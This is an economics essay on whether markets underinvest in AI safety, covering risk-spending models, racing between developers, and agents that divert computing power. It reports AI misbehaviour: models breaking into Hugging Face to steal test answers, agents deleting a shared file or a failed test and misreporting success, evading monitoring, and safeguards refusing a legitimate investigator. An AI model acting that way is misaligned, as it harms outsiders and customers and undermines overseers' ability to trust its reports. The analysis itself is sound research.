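The 65% in the first row depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that society ought to spend this much. He let the effectiveness of spending range from zero to almost complete because there is little evidence about how well it works. The case for spending is therefore strongest for measures that demonstrably reduce the risk, and for research that would show which measures do.

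Jones writes that society is "very likely underinvesting", but he gives no figure for what it spends now. A total would be hard to compile because much safety work also improves the product, so someone would have to decide how much of it to count. One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, enough to pay for about 19,000 investigations like OpenAI's into the Hugging Face breach, even at the experts' highest cost estimate. No developer has reported annual safety spending close to $290 billion. A shortfall by Jones's standard is therefore easy to believe, but its size is unknown.

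Jones's estimate also concerns what people would want to spend in their own interest if they could decide together, not what a developer would choose. He says the laboratories' actions have "huge externalities" and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.

### Why the best level of risk is rarely zero

Even the large sums in Jones's model leave some risk. Spending can eliminate at most half of the original risk. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years of output in total, removes about two thirds of that half and lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. People then prefer to keep the rest of their income rather than reduce the risk further.

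The model takes the development of AI as given, so it leaves out the more drastic option of not building it. Jones had considered that option in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), where he supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time chance of killing everyone, and asked how large a chance would be worth taking. He found, to his surprise, that fairly large risks can be acceptable if AI also helps people live longer.

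A simplified calculation shows why longer life matters so much. If an average American's life is valued at $10 million, the remaining 40 years are worth about 180 times annual consumption, or 4.5 times for each year. Suppose AI would double everyone's income. The added income is worth less to people than what they already have, because they have already met their most urgent needs. Under the formula for this effect in Jones's 2025 paper, a year of life is worth 5.5 − 1/c, where c is income relative to today's. Doubling income raises that value from 4.5 to 5, so the gamble is worth taking if the chance of surviving, multiplied by 5, exceeds 4.5, which means people should accept a risk of up to 10%.

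Under that formula, no amount of wealth can raise the value of a year above 5.5. With a common alternative, 4.5 + ln c, every doubling of income adds the same amount. The choice of formula matters a lot if AI makes people very rich, but not at all if it makes them live longer.

| What AI brings if nothing goes wrong | Highest acceptable risk, value of a year = 5.5 − 1/c | Highest acceptable risk, value of a year = 4.5 + ln c |
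|---|---|---|
| Income doubles | 10% | 13% |
| Income rises a hundredfold | 18% | 51% |
| Remaining life doubles, income stays the same | 50% | 50% |

These are the highest risks worth taking when the only alternative is to do without AI. A developer should still reduce the risk wherever doing so costs less than the reduction is worth. If doubling everyone's income carries an 8% risk, going ahead is better than stopping, but going ahead at a 5% risk is better still.

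### Developers would die too

Some people argue that a developer's interests don't conflict with everyone else's in a catastrophe of this kind, because the company's founders and staff have families and want to live, so they already have every reason to be careful.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example has 5,000 employees and values each of their lives at $10 million, or $50 billion in all. Its loss in a catastrophe rises from $1 trillion to $1.05 trillion, and the value it puts on cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points rises from $1 billion to $1.05 billion, so it still will not pay $5 billion for that reduction. The social loss must then include everyone else's deaths too. At the same value per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so including deaths on both sides makes the gap much wider.

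The founder might decide based on her own interests rather than the company's. If she owns a tenth of the company, the $5 billion precaution costs her $500 million and saves her $100 million through her share of the losses it prevents. It also raises her chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, but for that to be worth the remaining $400 million, she would have to value her own life at $400 billion, which is 40,000 times the official figure of $10 million. Very rich people may well value their lives at more than the official figure, but probably not by that much.

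The objection is more convincing when the question is whether to build a dangerous system at all. A founder who expects to die with everyone else will not knowingly accept a 90% risk of extinction for more money. Fear for her own life limits the risk she will take, but her limit may be higher than the public's because she stands to gain more. If AI would double an ordinary person's income and multiply hers by a hundred, the first formula gives limits of 10% for the ordinary person and 18% for her, and the second gives 13% and 51%. When the risk falls between the two limits, she will want to go ahead against the public's wishes.

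*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. This is more striking because, in the model, risks of a few per cent can easily be worth taking even for humanity. Selfish actors should accept more risk because they disregard future generations, and elderly ones also have few years of their own to lose.

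A shared danger also does not help if the founder misjudges it. Someone who sincerely believes that the risk is 0.01% when it is really 5% will take too little care even to protect herself. Because this is a mistake rather than an externality, making her bear everyone's losses would not fully correct it. A founder who expects a rival to build the same system anyway may also doubt that holding back would save her. And many harms would leave developers unhurt, as when the breach of Hugging Face put no one at OpenAI in physical danger.

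### Benefits to people outside the transaction

The calculations so far count the harm that AI may do to outsiders, but AI may also help them. A company that uses AI to discover a drug cannot charge everyone who later benefits from the science. Even the Hugging Face incident helped some outsiders, because OpenAI's models found flaws in the package software and OpenAI reported them to the software's maker, who could then repair them for other customers.

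In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that these benefits could be large enough to justify great risks. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that AI far more capable than humans would develop treatments for disease and ageing. He compares launching such a system to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

His simplest model compares life expectancies. People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. If medicine kept everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, they could expect around 1,400. Launching the system, with a probability x that it kills everyone at once, raises life expectancy if

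(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the hoped-for medicine. If AI added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

That model includes only two options, launching now and never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. A person with 40 years left on average has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year, if the chance stays constant. Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, which gives her an 80% chance of reaching the new era. If a year's research lowers the risk to 15%, waiting raises her chance to 0.975 × 0.85, or 83%. If it lowers the risk only to 19%, waiting reduces her chance to 79%. The delay is worthwhile if it removes more than about two percentage points of risk.

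In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and often zero when the initial risk is low. The best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future. Under many assumptions, he favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Bostrom considers only people who already exist and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. Including them would give more weight to avoiding extinction, as he argued in 2013. An average can also rise while most people lose. In terms of average life expectancy, a 96% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 96% of people in return for very long lives for the rest, a trade few would accept. Even when everyone faces the same odds, only a few people decide whether to take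 the gamble. Haggstrom, who is 58, applies this to himself in *Full speed ahead*, a critical response to Bostrom. He writes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has more influence than almost anyone over whether Haggstrom reaches 65.

AI's total effect on outsiders could be positive or negative. The developer in the earlier example would bear $1 trillion of a $100 trillion catastrophe. If releasing a system raises the risk of that catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the expected harm to outsiders is $99 billion. If the system also gives outsiders $300 billion in benefits that they do not pay for, they gain a net $201 billion, and a tax that stopped the release would make society worse off. If those unpaid benefits are only $50 billion, outsiders lose a net $49 billion.

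The developer can take too little care even when the total is positive. A precaution that costs $5 billion and removes the 0.1 points of risk is still worth $100 billion to society but only $1 billion to the developer, so the developer still leaves it out. The conclusion can change if a precaution also reduces the benefits to outsiders, because the developer ignores those too. Each precaution in the next table removes 0.1 points of risk.

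| Precaution | Cost to the developer | Benefits that outsiders lose | What the developer does | What would be best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More testing before release | $5 billion | None | Leaves it out | Do it |
| A long delay | $5 billion | $150 billion | Leaves it out | Leave it out |
| Refusing a whole class of requests | $0.5 billion | $150 billion | Does it | Leave it out |

In the last row, the developer is too cautious. Hugging Face encountered this problem on a small scale while investigating the breach. It sent records of the attack to commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use GLM-5.2 instead, a model anyone can download and run on their own machines.

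A precaution that causes little delay is worth more when the benefits Bostrom hopes for are larger. Removing one percentage point of extinction risk adds 0.4 years to people's life expectancy if they have 40 years ahead of them, and 14 years if they could have 1,400. Larger benefits also make long delays do more harm, because people who die while waiting lose the 1,400 years.

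## Checking what the market already supplies

An AI system that misbehaves often harms its own customer first. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone. A business that relies on agents wants to avoid both, so it has a reason to pay more for an agent that behaves better.

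Similar defects turn up in real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to update, then reported that the update was complete.

The case for the market is strongest when the defect that annoys customers also endangers outsiders. Reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in how its work is scored instead of doing the work, may be such a defect. OpenAI's models did this when they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to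 cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If that holds generally, a developer that trains its models not to cheat customers also makes breaches like the one at Hugging Face less likely, and outsiders get this protection without paying for it.

Business customers also want control. A bank will not let an agent move money unless it can limit, review and stop the agent's actions. All of this gives developers a commercial reason to work on alignment with the operator, but much less reason to work on alignment with society, because a fraudster also wants an agent that follows instructions exactly.

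### Evidence on what customers pay for

There is very little direct evidence of how much customers will pay for safety. Researchers could compare the prices of models that are equally capable but not equally safe, or measure how many customers leave a developer after an incident. Contracts would show which guarantees buyers insist on, but companies rarely publish them.

Share prices could show whether investors expect a developer to lose business after an accident. Economists would compare the developer's share price with the rest of the market in the days around the accident. OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly when its models broke into Hugging Face, so economists cannot use this method for the best-known case. If a developer is part of a much larger company, such as Google, the effect of one incident on the share price could be too small to detect.

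Complaints are easier to find. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, taken from public posts. The reports are unverified, and an AI classifier rated 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. They show that some users notice misbehavior and are annoyed enough to write about it, but not whether those users stopped paying.

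Economists can work out what a profit-seeking company would do under stated assumptions, even without data on purchases. Two papers from 2026 do this, one for ordinary accidents that harm a developer's customers and one for AI agents that misuse the computers they run on.

### Tsoy's model of a provider and its clients

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one provider that supplies a language model to several competing companies. In Tsoy's example, the companies are travel agencies that use the model to run a chatbot, which may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. When it does, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. The provider loses nothing directly, because it does not fully control how the agencies train and use the model.

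A client's cost of serving one customer is

a + b/nᵝ

where n is the effective amount of safety training data behind its chatbot, a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, b is the size of the accident cost that training can reduce, and β is how quickly this cost falls as data are added. The provider and the clients can both add data. The provider's data improve the chatbots of all the clients, while a client's data improve only its own but suit its business better.

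The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each client then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much safety training to add and competes with the other clients for customers. In the negotiation, the provider and the client split the profit the client gains from having the model, so the provider profits from safety even though it doesn't pay for accidents. For example, if they have equal bargaining power and the fee is a flat subscription, a safety improvement worth $4 million to the client raises the fee by $2 million.

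Competing clients invest more in safety than would maximise the combined profit of the provider and its clients. An agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. This raises the agency's profit, but part of the increase is profit its rivals lose, which adds nothing to the combined total.

The size of the excess depends on how similar the clients' products are, which Tsoy measures from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose that there are five clients, that doubling the safety data halves the avoidable accident cost, and that the clients do some of the training themselves.

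| Similarity of the clients' products | Safety data, compared with the level that maximises industry profit | Safety data, compared with the level that maximises profit plus consumers' gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% more | 3% less |
| 0.8 | 91% more | 9% more |

The last column includes what consumers gain from cheaper services but not what they lose in accidents, so the 9% excess does not mean the chatbots are too safe. When Tsoy adds the harm to consumers, the best level of safety rises if training can prevent most of that harm. Otherwise it can fall, because lower costs lead to more use, and each use carries some harm that training cannot prevent.

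Competition does not always increase safety in absolute terms either. As more clients enter the market, each sells less and has less to gain from a safer chatbot, so it invests less in safety.

The provider pays the full cost of its safety work but collects only part of the value. Suppose an improvement costs it $12 million and is worth $4 million to each of five clients, or $20 million in all. With equal bargaining power, the provider can raise its fees by only $10 million, so it does not make the improvement. The clients would be willing to cover the cost together, but each negotiates separately, and only after the provider has decided what to spend. Charging by the amount of text processed leads the provider to underinvest more than charging a flat subscription does, because it captures even less of the value.

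Whether this leaves the chatbots less safe depends on whether the clients already add safety training of their own. If they do, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out, and the result is mainly waste, because five companies each pay for training that the provider could have done once. If they don't, nobody makes up the shortfall, but in that case the provider may also invest more than would maximise industry profit. A client without the model would fall behind rivals that have it, so each client will pay more for a safe model than it is worth to the industry.

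Tsoy also asks what happens if the provider becomes liable for part of the cost of accidents. If the law only moves existing liability from the clients to the provider, the fees rise to cover it and the level of safety does not change. This resembles Coase's cattle-raiser, whose herd stays the same size whether or not he is liable. Additional liability usually increases investment in safety, but can reduce it if training can prevent few of the accidents, because the business becomes less profitable.

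The model covers frequent, fairly small errors that become rarer with more training data, and it excludes catastrophic risk. Its clients pay for safety only because the errors cost them money. Like the hospital in the earlier example, they have little reason to pay for safeguards against misuse by strangers.

### Pinter's model of AI agents that divert computing power

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether market prices can restrain a misaligned system after a company has bought it. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, assumes that each company hands its computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent uses some of the capacity for the company's work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without writing the software that the owner wanted. It divides the capacity so as to maximise

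m × (profit from useful work) + (score on the unauthorised task)

where m is the share of its profit that the company can expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster. The score rises as the agent diverts more capacity, but by less each time. The owner knows what the agent is maximising but cannot enforce how it uses the capacity.

When agents everywhere divert more capacity from useful work, companies have less useful AI for their workers to use, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI more profitable, which gives each agent a reason to return some capacity to useful work. In the economy Pinter uses as an illustration, halving useful capacity lowers output by 13% but raises the profit from one more unit of useful capacity by 74%. If wages stayed the same, that profit would rise by 59%. Agents have this incentive only because their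 objective includes the company's profit.

Diversion can also harm other companies, as the breach of Hugging Face did. Pinter therefore assumes that as agents across the economy divert more capacity, a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely. The disaster reduces profits but not the agents' scores on the unauthorised task. As it becomes more likely, the expected profit from useful work falls, and agents divert still more. This feedback would disappear if the disaster reduced scores and profits by the same proportion.

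An economy can therefore settle at different levels of diversion. Agents divert more when they expect others to divert more, because useful work is then less worth doing, so expectations of low and high diversion can each prove correct. In Pinter's illustration, a disaster would destroy 99% of output, and three levels of diversion match the expectations behind them.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Share of profit that companies expect to keep |
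|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% |

The middle row is unstable. If agents repeatedly revise their expectations to match what they have just seen, a small error there grows until diversion reaches either 3% or 87%. The outer two rows are stable, so two otherwise identical economies could end up with very different amounts of misbehaviour.

### Why a charge on AI capacity can help or hurt

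In Pinter's basic model, which has a single industry, companies that choose their own capacity install too much. Each owner ignores the effect of its purchase on the chance of disaster, which is an ordinary externality. It also ignores that more capacity increases the demand for workers and so raises wages, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents at other companies to divert more.

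The effect on wages is a pecuniary externality, meaning that it affects others only through changed prices or wages. In textbook theory, such effects are not inefficient when markets are complete and competitive, because one side gains what the other loses. Here they do cause a net loss, because owners cannot control their agents and the change in wages makes the agents behave worse. In one of Pinter's examples, companies install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best.

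With two industries, the answer can change. Suppose consumers buy products that combine software with devices. If device makers install more AI capacity, they produce more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software then rises. This makes useful work on software more profitable, so the agents in that industry divert less.

The two industries in Pinter's numerical example can stand for software and devices. Agents divert about 61% of capacity in the first and 0.25% in the second. The government introduces a small charge on each unit of capacity and returns the money to households. The table shows how fast each quantity changes as the charge rises from zero.

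| Charge on | Software capacity | Device capacity | Total diversion | Human welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | −0.440 | +0.019 | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Devices | +0.021 | −0.484 | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both | −0.419 | −0.465 | −0.256 | +0.022 |

A charge on software capacity helps because it shrinks the industry in which agents divert most. Charging for device capacity reduces the number of devices, which makes software less scarce and leads agents in the software industry to divert more, so that charge hurts. Charging both industries still helps, since the gain from the software charge outweighs the loss from the device charge.

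Pinter repeated the exercise with 27 combinations of values for how strongly the agents' objectives favour the unauthorised task. A small charge on both industries raised welfare in all of them, and a small expansion of the device industry raised it in 25. But expanding the device industry no longer helps if customers can easily substitute one product for the other. A government that wanted to charge only one industry would therefore need to know a good deal about how agents behave in each.

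Pinter also lets owners buy verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for work it has not done. Owners may buy too much of it, even though the protection it gives other companies is a reason to expect them to buy too little. If every company verifies more, useful work expands and wages rise, so each owner gains less than it expected. The result is clearer if companies fund the extra verification by installing slightly less capacity. Agents then divert less with almost no loss of useful work, and welfare rises.

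### Asking language models for the missing numbers

No one knows how much capacity AI agents divert, so Pinter asked four language models, three times each, to imagine 10,000 software companies over one year. The models estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no risk of a common disaster, how likely a disaster would be if agents diverted 10%, and how much income would survive it. Pinter then put the answers into the single-industry model.

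Each of the twelve sets of central estimates gave a single level of diversion, between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, with a chance of disaster between 0.1% and 1.3%. The feedback from shared risk added little to diversion, at most 0.13 percentage points.

This shows that the high-diversion outcome does not follow from the values the language models rated most plausible. It is weak evidence of how much real agents divert. The low level of diversion comes mostly from the language models' estimates, as Pinter acknowledges, and it varies by model. Estimates of diversion without disaster risk were 1% to 2% from the versions of Claude and GPT, and 4% to 6.5% from those of Gemini and Grok. The twelve answers are also not independent, because they came from four systems that probably learned from much of the same text.

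The language models also described less likely scenarios, two of which implied about a 68% and an 83% chance of disaster. Using values within the ranges that one model gave, Pinter could even construct a case with three possible levels of diversion. Better estimates would need data on how much capacity agents divert and how they respond to changes in prices and reward rules.

### When buyers cannot see safety

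Both papers assume that buyers know what they are getting. In Tsoy's paper, clients negotiating the fee already know how often a model will cause accidents, and in Pinter's, owners know what their agents are maximising. Real buyers often know neither the accident rate nor the agent's objective.

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* showed how a market can be ruined when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Its main example was used cars. For AI, suppose a careful model is worth 100 to a customer and costs 85 to supply, while a careless one is worth 60 and costs 50. A customer who cannot tell them apart, and knows that half the models on sale are careful, will pay at most 80, the average value. The careful developer loses at least 5 on each sale at that price and withdraws. Customers then realise that only careless models remain and pay no more than 60. The careful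 model disappears even though customers wanted it and it offered the larger gain from trade, 15 compared with 10.

This does not happen if enough of the models are careful. In the example, customers will pay at least 85 when five eighths or more of the models are careful. Customers also learn from experience with a model, especially when its failures are obvious. They learn less when an agent quietly deletes a test and then reports success, and they learn nothing about a rare disaster that has not yet happened.

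Even professional testers find cheating hard to detect, and a customer without a testing team has little chance of doing better. The UK government's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to look for models that broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests without being asked to. It treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested had cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

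A careful developer can try to prove its quality by doing something that would be too expensive for a careless one, which economists call signalling. Suppose the developer promises to pay a customer 300 whenever its model fails badly. If a careful model fails for 2% of customers and a careless one for 20%, the promise costs the careful developer 6 per customer and the careless one 60. If the careless developer would gain less than 60 per customer by passing as careful, it would lose money by making the promise, so customers can trust a developer that makes it. But the promise covers only failures that customers notice, and it doesn't show whether the model harms other people.

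Independent tests can also reveal quality, although getting developers to cooperate may require audits and disclosure laws. InternetUA reports that most public information about the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own tests. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company, launched a public comparison partly to help businesses judge the risks of using a particular model. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, it has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and each model attempts every variant five times.

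| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The worst model in the table cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Buyers cannot reliably judge a model by its developer, since the cheating rates of Google DeepMind's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

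These rates measure how often the models on sale cheat, which doesn't establish what buyers want. The models were on sale before Gray Swan published the comparison, so few customers could have used it to choose between them. Customers who use a model that often cheats may not know that it does, may not mind for their purposes, or may mind but prefer its price or speed. A low rate also doesn't prove that customers demanded it. OpenAI may have reduced cheating because its own researchers rely on the same models, or because the Hugging Face breach embarrassed the company.

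Publishing the rates may eventually produce better evidence. If businesses now leave models that cheat often for others of similar price and ability, that would suggest they value honest agents but lacked the information to choose them. If they stay, lack of information was probably not the main obstacle. The rates should also stay informative longer than scores on a published benchmark, because Gray Swan keeps its test questions private.

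## Adding competition between developers

Customers who want reliable agents give developers a reason to compete on safety, but developers also compete to release capable models first. The International AI Safety Report (2026) points out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals. Competition becomes a race when being first brings an advantage, so each developer gains by moving faster than is best for developers as a group.

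A developer that ignores the public's losses takes too little care even if it has no rivals. Racing adds a separate problem because the developers also harm one another, and they may all go faster than they themselves would like.

### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a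 disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all choose the same safety, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, because it matters who finished first only if the system works. The team also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

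s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make disaster more likely. So does more information about the teams' capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it can take precautions only to the extent that it is ahead. If the second team is close behind, the leader takes almost no precautions.

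Adding teams can have the opposite effect if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Each team in this model chooses once, and the model doesn't include time, so it can't be used to work out how long a developer should wait or how much the wait would have to improve safety to be justified.

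### What a month of delay has to achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition between developers during a takeoff period. The period starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. The more it gives to capability research, the sooner it reaches the end of the takeoff period.

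The risk of losing control over AI grows with capability and shrinks as safety knowledge builds up. Safety knowledge keeps growing even when capability research slows down. A slower developer therefore knows more about how to control AI when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at that level. The value of a month, V, is the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay, where hazard is the sum of the monthly risks. A risk of 1% a month adds up to a hazard of 12% over a year, which gives an 11% chance of catastrophe because the catastrophe can happen only once.

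Whether developers accept another month depends on who decides.

Under a common rule, which is a limit or duty that binds every competing developer at once, they all wait together. Waiting a month lowers the hazard by V. It also lowers the present value of their expected earnings by r, the monthly discount rate, because those earnings arrive a month later. No developer's position in the race changes, so the wait is worthwhile if V ≥ r.

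Now suppose that each of N developers decides alone and that arriving early earns nothing extra. One developer's research causes only 1/N of the total hazard, so its own delay removes V/N, but it still loses r. It accepts a month's delay if V/N ≥ r, or V ≥ Nr. The delay protects its rivals just as much, but the developer ignores that benefit, which is an externality between developers.

In a race, the developer also gives up part of its chance of winning a commercial prize, such as market leadership. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by a fixed amount, and a number κ measures how strongly. Let π be the prize's share of what the whole industry will be worth. For developers who are level, a month's delay costs an extra κ(N − 1)π/N, so they accept it only if

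V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The main case has three developers, with r at 0.25% and κ at 0.075. This κ makes a developer with a year's lead 2.5 times as likely to win as a given rival. The prize is half the industry's value, so if each developer is worth 1 without the prize, the prize is worth 3. A developer level with its two rivals then has an expected value of 1 + 3/3 = 2. A month's delay lowers its chance of winning by 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points, which lowers its expected value by 0.05, or 2.5%. Discounting raises the loss to 2.75%. Since the developer's own delay removes only a third of V, V must be at least 8.25%.

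| Who decides | Accepts a month's delay if | V must be at least | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together, under a common rule | V ≥ r | 0.25% a month | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Each alone, with no reward for being early | V ≥ Nr | 0.75% a month | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each alone, in a race | V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.3% a month | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

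A racing developer therefore accepts a month's delay only if it brings 33 times the benefit that the three would require together. Even at the research share of 0.06%, research does not halt completely, because the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months and so grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months. If the common rule could delay the end by at most a year, the best possible result would be a 30-month takeoff with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

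The common rule in the table is the one that is best for the developers. It is not the social optimum because it leaves out what the public would lose in a catastrophe, which would favour going even more slowly, and what people would gain from having powerful AI sooner, which would favour going faster.

Gan also divides the extra risk between two causes: the prize, and developers ignoring the hazard they impose on one another. Removing the prize for being early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the original risk and the risk under the common rule. But if developers first start counting all of the hazard their own research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each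 other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as much safety benefit from a month's delay to make up for any private loss, including a worse chance at the prize.

### More developers, open publication and one developer's restraint

With two developers instead of three, V has to reach only 5.0% a month. The two developers put 11% of their computing power into capability research, take about 28 months and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With four, V has to reach 10.6% a month. The four developers put everything except the 5% reserved for safety into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. Each added rival gives a developer one more competitor to win the prize from, and each developer takes into account a smaller share of the total hazard.

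In these figures, the total hazard at a given pace is assumed to stay the same when more developers join. If each new developer adds its own hazard, developers may slow down as their number grows. But the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which have one to five developers.

If all developers published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule even if no such rule were in place. None could get ahead of the others, so there would be no reward for speed. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's systems equally, so each developer would weigh the hazard against the time saved just as the group would.

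Real publication is less complete than in the model. A delayed release gives the publisher a head start, and research that a company keeps private gives it a reason to speed up again. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read the findings. It counts only loss of control as a catastrophe, so it excludes the harm that criminals could do with published methods.

Restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this fall is about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. A promise by all three would not hold without enforcement, because each would gain by breaking it.

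Developers can also offset additional safety work by racing faster. In the main case, they give 5% of their computing power to safety research. If every developer had to give 25%, they would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also controlled their speed. They would speed up too if safety research became more productive. If it produced a quarter more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 66%, rather than the 63% it would reach if their speed stayed the same. Gan therefore does not expect the White House accord of September 2026 to slow the race, because it covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

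### How far the numbers depend on the assumptions

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are its judgements rather than measurements. Gan assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into capability research, then works out how strong the contest for the prize must be for them to choose that share. The model therefore takes the speed and danger of the race as given and calculates how much difference a common rule would make.

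| Scenario | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 75% | 6% |
| Racing at 50% research carries a 25% risk | 25% | 4% |
| Takeoff at 50% research lasts 9 months | 77% | 10% |
| Takeoff at 50% research lasts 36 months | 66% | 4% |
| The prize is a quarter of the industry's value | 49% | 6% |

The second row uses a recalculated value for the strength of the contest, and the rows below it keep the value from the main case. A common rule reduces the risk in every row, but by 69 percentage points in the first row and 21 in the second. When the risk is 25%, the prize also explains less than half of the gap on average, because racing at that speed does less harm to begin with.

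If racing at 50% research carried a risk below about 12%, a prize could not explain that speed in the model. At a risk of 10%, V is only 0.63% a month, less than the 0.75% that developers demand even when being early earns nothing, so they would go faster than 50% without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, which are below that threshold. But the surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the risk from one should be higher.

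The most important assumption is that delay makes AI safer. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, waiting would only add months of exposure, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The model also fixes each developer's safety effort and gives no value to serving customers. If developers could choose their safety effort, they would move all the computing power that serves customers into safety research, which no real company would do.

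### Racing when winning is a bad bet

In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study what happens when the same resources are divided among more companies. Each company splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but slows the company down. With more companies, a larger part of the total goes to speed, so AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Although the two models make different assumptions about resources, more rivals mean more risk in both.

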